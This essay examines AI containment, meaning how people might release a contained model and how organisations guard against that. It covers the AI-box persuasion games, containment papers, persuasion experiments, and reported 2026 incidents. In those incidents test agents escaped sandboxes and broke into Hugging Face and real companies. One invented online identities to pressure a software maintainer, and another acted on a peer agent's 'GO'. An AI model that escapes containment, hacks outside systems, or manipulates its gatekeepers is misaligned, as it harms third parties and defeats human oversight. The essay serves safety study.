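# The human decision to release a contained AI, and how organisations guard against it

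## What it means to release a contained AI

AI containment is the use of barriers to limit what an AI system can reach and who can reach it. The barriers can be technical, such as a network with no internet connection, or organisational, such as a rule about which employees may log in. Developers contain a system while they are still finding out what it can do, or after they have judged it too dangerous for general use. Sometimes the system itself gets past the barriers. A gatekeeper, a person with the power to release the system, can also open them even when they are working properly. Some writers on AI safety have called that person the weakest part of containment. Whether they are right depends partly on what a gatekeeper can release, how they can do it, and whether anyone can reverse it.

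### What there is to release

A trained AI model is a file containing the model weights, the numbers that the system learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the system if they also have computing hardware and the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The copy then runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Running a model also costs far less than training it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both older models now, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

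Older work on containment focused more on the running system than on the file. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes containment as stopping an artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities as broad as a person's) from tampering with its surroundings, and making sure that what its testers observe is genuine. The definition above is broader because it also covers the people who can reach the system.

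Sealing the system off completely would defeat the purpose of building it. One proposal for preventing a system from persuading people to release it is to let it answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. Babcock and his co-authors thought this would work but would make the system much less useful and harder to study. They sorted containment measures by how much they hinder development or the system itself. A light measure takes a developer about as much effort as adopting a software library, a medium one noticeably slows the work or the system, and a heavy one severely hinders it. Most of the proposals they found in earlier work were heavy, and they doubted that developers with competitors would accept them. Testers face a similar problem, because testing a system may be the only way to learn whether it is safe to test.

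Commercial demand also limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that run a model, because customers expect, as RAND pointed out, to reach it online at any hour. Even a model that no customer has seen has plenty of human contact through internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling access and monitoring. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. So a contained system in 2026 is rarely an isolated machine and is more likely to be a working tool with many authorised users.

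### Four routes out

A release is a human act that lets an AI system, or a copy of it, operate outside its containment. People can do this by copying the weights out, expanding the running system's access, removing its safeguards, or officially deploying or publishing it.

The most straightforward of these is copying the model's weights to a drive, a private cloud account or a file-sharing site. Anyone whose account can read the weights can attempt this, including certain engineers, system administrators and perhaps a contractor. RAND noted that most uses of weights do not require unrestricted reading of the whole file, so a developer can have most staff run the model through an interface that never gives them the file. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had cut the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain weights. Developers restrict access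 because they cannot recall a copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Someone can also leave the weights where they are and give the running system more access, such as an internet connection, passwords or permission to run code on other machines. Whoever configures the system's environment can do this, and that person may well be a junior engineer or an outside vendor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its test agents open internet access to measure what they could do in realistic conditions. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to plant malicious code in a public software project.

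The agents' activity began on 25 July, and AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, on 28 July. This route is only partly reversible, because an administrator can withdraw a permission in minutes but cannot undo what the system has already done with it. If the system has used its new connection to copy its own weights elsewhere, withdrawing the permission would no longer contain it.

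AI models have two kinds of safeguard, and people can remove either. Classifiers are filters around a model that block dangerous requests and outputs, while safety training shapes the model itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company tests models without the classifiers, and sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety training as well. Outside testers can also have filters removed. AISI, as a trusted partner, had the developers' cyberattack filters switched off for its July tests.

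Removing a safeguard amounts to a release when the system can already reach whatever the safeguard was protecting, even though the system itself hasn't moved. Inside a sealed test environment, removing one may be sensible. An employee may remove a safeguard without noticing, and Anthropic said in August that it was building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The developer can switch the safeguards back on while it still hosts the model, but once the weights are outside, whoever holds a copy decides whether to keep the safeguards on.

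Official deployment breaks no rules. The company's leaders approve it, and the public gets access. Whether they can reverse it depends on how the model is deployed. In a hosted deployment, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests to them, so the developer can turn the service off. Anthropic had to do this on 12 June 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. barring foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had disabled both for every customer by late evening. Anthropic said Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. Access was restored about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026).

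A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of publication whose signatories include Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI, accepts that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that publication is still often right, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, outsiders can find flaws that a closed company would miss, and attackers can breach closed systems too. A release is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but an irreversible release leaves less room for error.

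### Escape, theft and accident

An AI system can also escape, meaning that it gets out of its containment without anyone deciding to let it out. In the clearest example so far, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that separated them from the internet during internal security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally and had no plans to release publicly.

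In theft by outsiders, an intruder breaks into the network and copies the weights without help from an insider or the AI system. The copy is as irretrievable as one that an employee carries out, but the defences differ because an intruder, unlike an employee, has to get past the login.

People often treat these cases as the same. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to this in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He pointed out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, and Anthropic and Meta connected theirs by accident.

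The accidents are hard to classify. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the test environment had left the connection open. This resembles a release because human error opened the path, but it also resembles an escape because nobody decided to let anything out. Anthropic contrasted the open path its models used with the software flaw that OpenAI's models had to exploit. "Accidental connection" is probably the most accurate name. Requiring a second person's approval doesn't help when nobody knows they are making a decision, but a check of the network settings would have caught the open connection.

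Experts disagree about how much emphasis to put on human choices in such incidents. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the choices that made the incidents possible. People built agents to find security holes, she said, put them in flawed or permissive environments, and got the behaviour they had asked for. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, was more struck by how often the agents took routes that nobody had authorised, and that several developers had the same problem. Both descriptions fit the July incidents, but they imply different priorities for what to fix first.

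### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access, such as an employee, a contractor or an executive. In CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency draws the circle somewhat wider and includes anyone who used to have access, or who has inside knowledge of the organisation. Bad intent is not part of the definition. The agency describes the threat as an insider using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm, and the U.S. Department of Commerce has the same phrase in its definition of insider risk. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, read such definitions as covering even people who believe that what they are doing is righteous or harmless. (Their own proposal is that governments should treat AI models as insiders too. Keeping the word for people makes it easier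 to tell a release from an escape.)

The most obvious insider is one who acts on purpose, such as an engineer who copies the weights knowing that the company forbids it. CISA attributes intentional acts to personal gain or a grievance, which fits a resentful employee or one recruited by a criminal group. This explanation fits much less well when someone takes the weights because they believe the public should have them or the system should be free.

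A deceived insider lets the AI out because they believe a false story. CISA's nearest category is the accidental threat, such as an employee who clicks on a link in a fraudulent email. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the agency's updated guide of September 2026 has new material on AI as a means of manipulating or deceiving people. AISI's July incident included an attempt of this kind, in which an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of the software project to approve its code. He refused. His position was much like a gatekeeper's, although he was guarding a code repository rather than an AI system.

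Careless insiders know the rule and ignore it, without being deceived or wanting anything in particular. CISA gives the example of an employee who lets a stranger follow them through a secure door. Babcock and colleagues similarly warned that developers working on an AI system with no outside connection may connect it themselves to get around a technical problem.

The official definitions of insider threat are harder to apply to a chief executive who approves a deployment, because that executive is using authority exactly as the organisation intends. CISA's general definition concerns harm to the organisation, so it would not cover an executive who ordered a release that was excellent for the company and bad for everyone else. The Commerce Department's definition concerns harm to the security of the United States, so it could cover the organisation's own leaders.

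### The example laboratory

Some questions about insiders involve arithmetic, which is easier to follow with fixed numbers. The example laboratory is an invented company with one contained model, which is deployed internally and whose weights take up 2 terabytes. That order of magnitude is realistic, since RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. The weights would fit on a portable drive.

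Forty people at the laboratory can copy the weights. Each has an assumed 0.5% chance per year of deciding alone to release them, which is called a unilateral release. The 0.5% is not based on any survey or record of incidents, and it treats the forty people as interchangeable, which they would not be. It also covers only deliberate copying, so it leaves out any risk from deceived or careless employees and from the chief executive.

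## The argument that people are the weakest part of containment

The 0.5% in the example laboratory covers employees who decide on their own to release the model. Writers on AI safety have worried more about another possibility, that the AI system itself will talk a gatekeeper into it. Set out as premises, their argument is this:

1. People have to communicate with a contained system, because they gain nothing from a system that they can neither question nor observe.
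2. Somebody has the power to open the barriers.
3. Words, offers or sympathy can move that person to use the power.
4. The technical barriers will not stop that person, because their designers built them to open for whoever holds the key.

If all of this is true, a persuasive enough system can get out through its gatekeeper, however good the technology is. But people are the weakest part of containment only if the technical barriers would hold out longer than the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper whom one system in a thousand could persuade would be a serious flaw, but if the laboratory's network failed every month, the network would be weaker.

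Each premise also points to a defence. A developer can narrow the system's communication channel, divide the key among several people, pick gatekeepers who are hard to persuade, or build a barrier that one person cannot open alone. Each of these costs money or reduces convenience, and the early debate was largely about whether anyone needed them.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, published the best-known version of the argument in 2002 as a dialogue. One speaker wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other accepts the hardware but objects that "humans are not secure", and that a system which thinks faster and better than any person would make its programmers want to let it out. The first speaker answers that he could just say no, and can't imagine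 anything that would change his mind.

Yudkowsky thought people who gave this answer were mistaking a limit of their imagination for a fact about the world. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he wrote that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, they just haven't found one yet. That is fair, but their failure to think of one doesn't show that one exists either. He needed an example, so he offered to play the AI himself.

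In the game, one person plays a contained AI and the other plays its gatekeeper. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out, and otherwise pays the gatekeeper a small sum agreed in advance. Both promise to reveal the outcome and nothing else.

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let him out, although McFadzean knew the result of the first game and had said that it proved nothing. People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games on those terms. He won one and lost two, which gave him three wins in five games. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

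A gatekeeper who released the AI in 2002 gave up a payment of $10 or $20, while one who did so in the later games had to pay thousands of dollars. The higher stakes may have helped the later gatekeepers hold out, but the gatekeepers also differed. The two in 2002 sincerely doubted that even a superhuman AI could persuade them, whereas the later ones seemed merely curious to Yudkowsky. Five games is also a small sample. Even if they had been independent trials with randomly chosen gatekeepers, three wins in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% (the 95% confidence interval).

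Other people have played since, and the AI usually loses. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two victories in 2013, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage had lost a game that January and lost two more in September. Tuxedage wrote in the comments that AI victories were "definitely the exception" and knew of no one else but Yudkowsky who had won as the AI, then added a link to one more such win. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of giving in.

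### What the rules leave out

Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after his second game. He wanted to test the narrow claim that nothing could persuade a gatekeeper who had firmly decided to refuse. The rules therefore remove most of the protections an organisation would give its gatekeeper, as well as some of the AI's best options.

| In the game | In a real laboratory | Whom the rule helps |
|---|---|---|
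| One gatekeeper has sole power and may not consult anyone real | The laboratory can require several people to agree | The AI player |
| If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week | The gatekeeper can actually take the week | The AI player |
| The AI player decides the result of every test, including an inspection of the AI's code | Staff can run the test and see | The AI player |
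| The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats | A capable system might have something real to offer | The gatekeeper |
| Tricking the gatekeeper doesn't count as a win | A trick works as well as an argument | The gatekeeper |
| The gatekeeper may refuse for no reason, or drop out of character | The gatekeeper may have a job that depends on useful conversation with the system | The gatekeeper |

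The rule about trickery excludes even tricks that would let a real AI escape. If the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint from the AI for a machine that builds things atom by atom, or gives it an internet connection intended only for reading, the AI still hasn't won under Yudkowsky's rules, because the gatekeeper hasn't voluntarily decided to free it. So the games don't test how easily someone could deceive a gatekeeper, which may well be easier than persuading one to free the AI.

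Skipping the delay matters at least as much, and there is a little evidence for this. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper whom Tuxedage beat, was asked afterwards whether letting the AI out had been right. SoundLogic was unsure at first, but later, "after a fair bit of thought", no longer stood by the decision. SoundLogic didn't think it had been a momentary lapse, because the state of mind had lasted quite a while, but it did pass. A laboratory that made its gatekeepers wait a week before any release would have stopped this one, though a persuasive system could presumably use the week to keep persuading them.

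The rules also give the gatekeeper the right to release the AI, not just the ability. Yudkowsky explicitly set aside the case of a night janitor with a mobile phone, who might let a system out of a badly run laboratory without anyone's permission. The forty people in the example laboratory are closer to the janitor, since all of them can copy the weights but none has permission to take a copy outside. Yudkowsky listed some variants that are nearer to this situation. In one, a whole committee has to agree. In another, every member of a group is able to free the AI but is allowed to do so only together with the others, and the AI can speak to each of them in secret. He told anyone interested to run these themselves, as he didn't have the time.

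### How much weight the games can bear

Yudkowsky kept his transcripts secret because, he argued, people who read them would say that this particular argument wouldn't have worked on them, and go on thinking that they were safe. The worry is reasonable, but secrecy also prevents anyone outside the game from telling whether the AI player won by persuasion that would work in a laboratory, or because, say, the gatekeeper came to think that a win would be good publicity for AI safety. Hal Finney, one of the first readers of the rules, suggested that other people should question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that they could at least judge how firm the refusal was. Tuxedage's win was checked only to a limited extent, by another forum member who read the log and confirmed that both players had followed the rules.

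The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who wanted to rely on containment for superhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. It isn't clear which way this skews the results. Having a public position to defend may have made these people harder to persuade, but they may also have underestimated the persuasion they would face. They were not security staff and had no training.

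Reporting has also been incomplete. Yudkowsky never added his three later games to the page that describes the experiment, so it lists only two games, both wins. On the same page, he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

People draw opposite lessons from the gap between the game and reality. A superhuman system might be far more persuasive than any human player, in which case the games understate the danger. But a gatekeeper in the game releases nothing and at worst loses some money, so perhaps the games overstate it. Nobody knows how large either effect is. The games do show that some people can be talked into a release, since a few gatekeepers who could have kept saying no eventually said yes to a human opponent with nothing real to offer. They can't show how often a trained employee would give in to an actual model. Controlled experiments on persuasion are much better evidence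 about that.

### The containment papers of 2010 to 2017

Academics took up the problem in the following decade, focusing at first mostly on the channel between the system and its gatekeeper. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof" system from which no information could get out. He thought it would be pointless, because people could get something from the system only by observing it, which would let information out. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They judged it might be safer than an unrestricted system but still dangerous, in part because its answers could influence the people who read them.

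In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to limit a contained AI's communication so tightly that it could not persuade anyone. He ranked kinds of communication by how much information they carry, looked for questions that people could safely ask, and proposed restricting a system to a few multiple-choice questions. In the strictest version, these are yes-or-no questions, and a secure process shuffles the answers before anyone reads them, so the system can hardly convey an argument to a gatekeeper.

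In 2016, Babcock and colleagues used the box games as evidence for limits of this kind. They concluded that developers shouldn't let an untrusted system hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence, and that at a still higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. They cited Yudkowsky's wins, the gatekeepers' financial reason to refuse, and replications by others. They didn't mention the losses in that passage, which makes the evidence look stronger than it was.

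A year later, the same three researchers published *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017), which gives a longer list of human failures. Besides the persuasive AI, it includes an employee who releases the system for ideological reasons, spies attracted by a working prototype, and staff who make mistakes under stress. A system might also get a message to someone who doesn't understand it, since freeing the system could be as simple as plugging something in. Even a tripwire, an automatic monitor that shuts the system down when something looks wrong, depends on people, because developers may turn it off if it keeps raising false alarms.

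They do give one reason for optimism. Most research on human error in security is about laypeople or staff scattered across a large company. Only a very small number of people need to deal directly with a contained AI, so a developer can screen them and train them carefully. They do, however, warn that those few people might face extremely clever trickery.

Only part of this counterpoint still holds. Contact with unreleased models is no longer rare, because developers' own staff now use them as everyday tools. But most people who talk to a model cannot release it. An engineer who can neither read a model's weights nor change its network settings has little that the model could usefully ask for, even if the engineer works with it all day. The people to screen and train are those who could release it, including the forty in the example laboratory who have access to the weights. The other employees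 still matter somewhat, because any of them could pass on a request to one of the forty.

In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues saw encouraging progress on the human side of containment, thanks to the narrow channels that Yampolskiy had proposed. But they wrote that researchers had done "essentially no work" on preventing a system from hacking its way to the internet. They also checked the main products for sandboxing, which means running a program in isolation from the rest of a computer, and learned that someone had found a critical flaw in each one within the previous two years. They expected ordinary security methods to help a good deal. Still, specialists in containment already had grounds to doubt that the technical barriers would hold longer than the human gatekeeper would.

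### The escapes of 2026

In 2026 the major developers disclosed a series of cases in which models escaped their test environments without a gatekeeper deciding to release them. The earliest disclosure, in April, was the mildest. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic put its Claude Mythos Preview model in a restricted environment and told it to try to get out. It succeeded, and the researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email. The model also published details of what it had done. The escape was a failure of the barrier in a test Anthropic had asked for.

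OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that an unreleased model had, without being asked, got onto the internet and posted its test results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite an instruction to keep them private. At least ten weeks had passed between the event and the disclosure, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved its safeguards and then brought it back.

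A day later the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which is the hardest case for the view that containment depends on the gatekeeper. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit software flaws to obtain a hidden answer. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many agents stuck on those tasks looked for solutions elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they got deep into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI described the incident as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

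No gatekeeper gave in, and for more than a week the people who might have refused didn't know there was anything to refuse. Persuasion did come up in one exchange, when an agent proposed politely emailing the owner of an outside dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The reply was not to do it unless the others explicitly agreed. This is one exchange among a great many messages, but it shows agents that were already breaking into computers hesitating to approach a person.

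The agents could be persuaded too. One had paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. This suggests that giving the gatekeeper's job to an AI model may not solve the problem.

Much of what Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed goes back to one outside tester, Irregular, though the disclosures can look like three further escapes. Anthropic's models had found an open internet connection in Irregular's test environment. Irregular had also given a fictional target company a name that matched a real web domain. The models were told to break into the fictional company, and a few broke into the real one. Meta confirmed its case in early August (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). On 18 September, Google disclosed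 three break-ins from May. An Irregular spokesperson said these involved the same security issues as the other companies' cases (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). OpenAI's models had been in Irregular's tests too, and OpenAI likewise blamed a misconfiguration and saw no sophisticated escape.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* goes further and treats all the customer disclosures after Anthropic's as the same underlying issue. Irregular was the tester, so it has an interest in counting one problem instead of four. Still, a list of four companies seems to overstate how many times separate barriers failed, because the shared cases were accidental connections with no working barrier for the models to overcome.

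These failures were rare per test. Irregular reported them in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. Even at that rate, a developer that ran 100,000 tests would expect about four such runs, and a person reading a sample of the logs would probably miss them all.

Because the barrier was missing, the outcome depended on what each model did. Google's Gemini stopped when it became clear that the companies were real. Anthropic found that its newest model also stopped, but that an older one, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on even after recognising in its reasoning that a system was real. Anthropic also said that none of its models had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

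Almost all of these facts come from the companies involved. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette in *When AI goes rogue* that the companies' accounts were plausible but that the public couldn't fully verify them. He said that outsiders can't know whether similar incidents had happened many times before, and that a company might even gain from publicising an incident that makes its model look powerful. The box games have a similar weakness, because the participants decide what everyone else gets to see. The Hugging Face case is better supported, because the victim detected the intrusion independently and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately.

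The Hugging Face incident shows that an AI system can get out without a person letting it out, so the human decision isn't decisive in the sense of being necessary. It may still be decisive in another sense, because nothing that happened in 2026 counts against the claim that a person with enough access can let a system out whatever the technical barriers are.

A release by a person could also be harder to reverse. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it. It could not have done that to a copy that an employee had carried out, or to a model that had copied its own weights elsewhere. Transformer reported that safety researchers at the leading companies are working to prevent such self-copying. For now, release by a person is the better established way for a company to lose control of a model permanently.

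### Whether the choice of settings counts as a human decision

A defender of the original argument can reply, much as Melanie Mitchell did, that people were responsible for the 2026 incidents because they chose the settings and the schedule.

This argument has considerable force, because a choice by OpenAI's staff made the escape far more likely. OpenAI had intentionally left its usual safeguards off to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what that earlier behaviour meant, and the tests were running again by 8 July. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. It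 also estimated that its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight, but an effect of that size is hard to dismiss.

Time pressure played a part elsewhere. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests involving thousands of simulations. It normally checks that a fictional company name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known domain. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how tests that normally have internet access were supposed to run. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, was surprised that the developers weren't watching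 their models in real time. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about the company's governance for authorising weaker safeguards during tests, treating the choice of settings as a decision someone should answer for.

The reply is convincing about who is responsible, but it doesn't support the argument about gatekeepers, because it changes what counts as the human decision. The original claim was about a person who knows that the system is contained and decides to let it out because the system has persuaded them. None of the staff in these incidents was in that position. They switched off safeguards for their own reasons, believing that the barriers would hold or that the internet connection was closed. If every choice that makes an escape easier counts as a decision to release, then people are the weakest part of every machine, since people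 build them all, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to fix.

Someone who fears a persuasive AI will look for gatekeepers who are good at saying no, and will limit what the system can say to them. Neither measure would have closed Irregular's internet connection or ensured that OpenAI's staff knew in early July what their colleagues had seen in May. To do that, a developer needs people to check the settings before a test begins, monitors that run during it, and a way for warnings to reach whoever can stop it.

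The decision to restart a test comes closest to combining the two problems. After a security incident, someone with authority must judge whether the system is safe to run again, often while colleagues wait for results. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, its staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants shutdowns in serious cases to eventually be automatic.

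## How well AI systems persuade people

In persuasion experiments, researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to talk with a model, a human persuader or neither, and measured the effects. Unlike the gatekeepers in the AI-box games, these people were not guarding anything. The results show how far a model can sway an ordinary person on an ordinary question, but applying them to an employee who can copy a model's weights requires care.

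### Debaters, canvassers and models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made an unusual effort to find strong human opponents for the AI. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group discussed a neutral topic with a model.

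The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. The human side also included professional canvassers, whose job is to ask strangers to support a cause. The models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, beat every group.

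| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (percentage points) | The AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

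Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human length and pace, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the models also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

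A laboratory could make a contained system less persuasive by capping how much it writes and how fast. This would be much easier to work with than Yampolskiy's multiple-choice questions. But the slowed models still shifted opinion by nearly 10 points, so staff would still face a system about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence.

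Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This fading doesn't help if a release takes one afternoon, since a person can copy a file while still convinced. It could help a laboratory that imposes a wait, but follow-ups after several months don't measure how much of the effect would remain after a week.

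### Persuading people of something false

A system that argued for its own release might have to convince someone of a falsehood, such as that a connection was harmless. Policy debates can't test this well because their questions have no agreed correct answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz instead in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Of their 1,242 participants, some earned money for correct answers and others for steering a quiz taker towards an assigned answer, whether it was right or wrong. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much less capable than current models.

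Quiz takers agreed with the model 67.5% of the time and with the paid humans 59.9% of the time. When the assigned answer was wrong, they agreed with the model 45.7% of the time and with the humans 35.4% of the time. The last two figures overstate the deception, because people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong. Accuracy is a better measure. It was 70.2% for people working alone, 62.4% for those a human tried to mislead, and 55.1% for those the model tried to mislead.

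The model's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each quiz question. Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while the model argued for the wrong one, and who had presumably seen through it. Compliance with the model fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after this, while compliance with human persuaders barely fell in the same situation. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that catching a system in one falsehood makes a person harder to persuade afterwards.

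In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four experiments discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had nearly all its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version was about as persuasive as this one in both directions. Participants found the model more informative and less adversarial when it argued for the theory, so being misled may not feel unpleasant.

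In these experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reduced belief to below its starting level, and an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. Neither remedy would do much for containment. Correcting an employee's belief after a release doesn't recover a copy of the weights, and a developer that contains a system because it may not follow instructions can't rely on telling it to be truthful. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, which is more encouraging, but refusing a request to mislead is only weak evidence of how a model behaves when deception would help it finish a task.

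### Outside the survey

People in these experiments had signed up for a conversation and were paid to finish it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to normal use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third also had an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

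Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users stay for a whole argument.

That is reassuring about slow, hidden manipulation of staff, at least on a subject that comes up only by chance. But access and permissions come up constantly in an AI developer's work. An employee whose job is to question a contained system will also hear its arguments in full, so the 21-point result is at least as relevant to that person as the 1-point result.

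Tadepalli (2026) raises a broader objection in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-persuade experts, yet he finds no evidence of this persuasion working in the real world. One likely reason is that people don't give the models enough attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to keep people in a text conversation for 14 minutes outside a paid survey. A developer's own staff may spend far longer than that with a model every working day, so the failure of mass persuasion is weaker evidence about staff than about voters.

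The evidence on whether AI systems can get people to act, as well as change their minds, is mixed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the debating experiments, found sizeable effects on political behaviour. It also found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, so a model that is better at changing minds may be no better at getting people to act. In Costello and colleagues' work, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in it but had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote.

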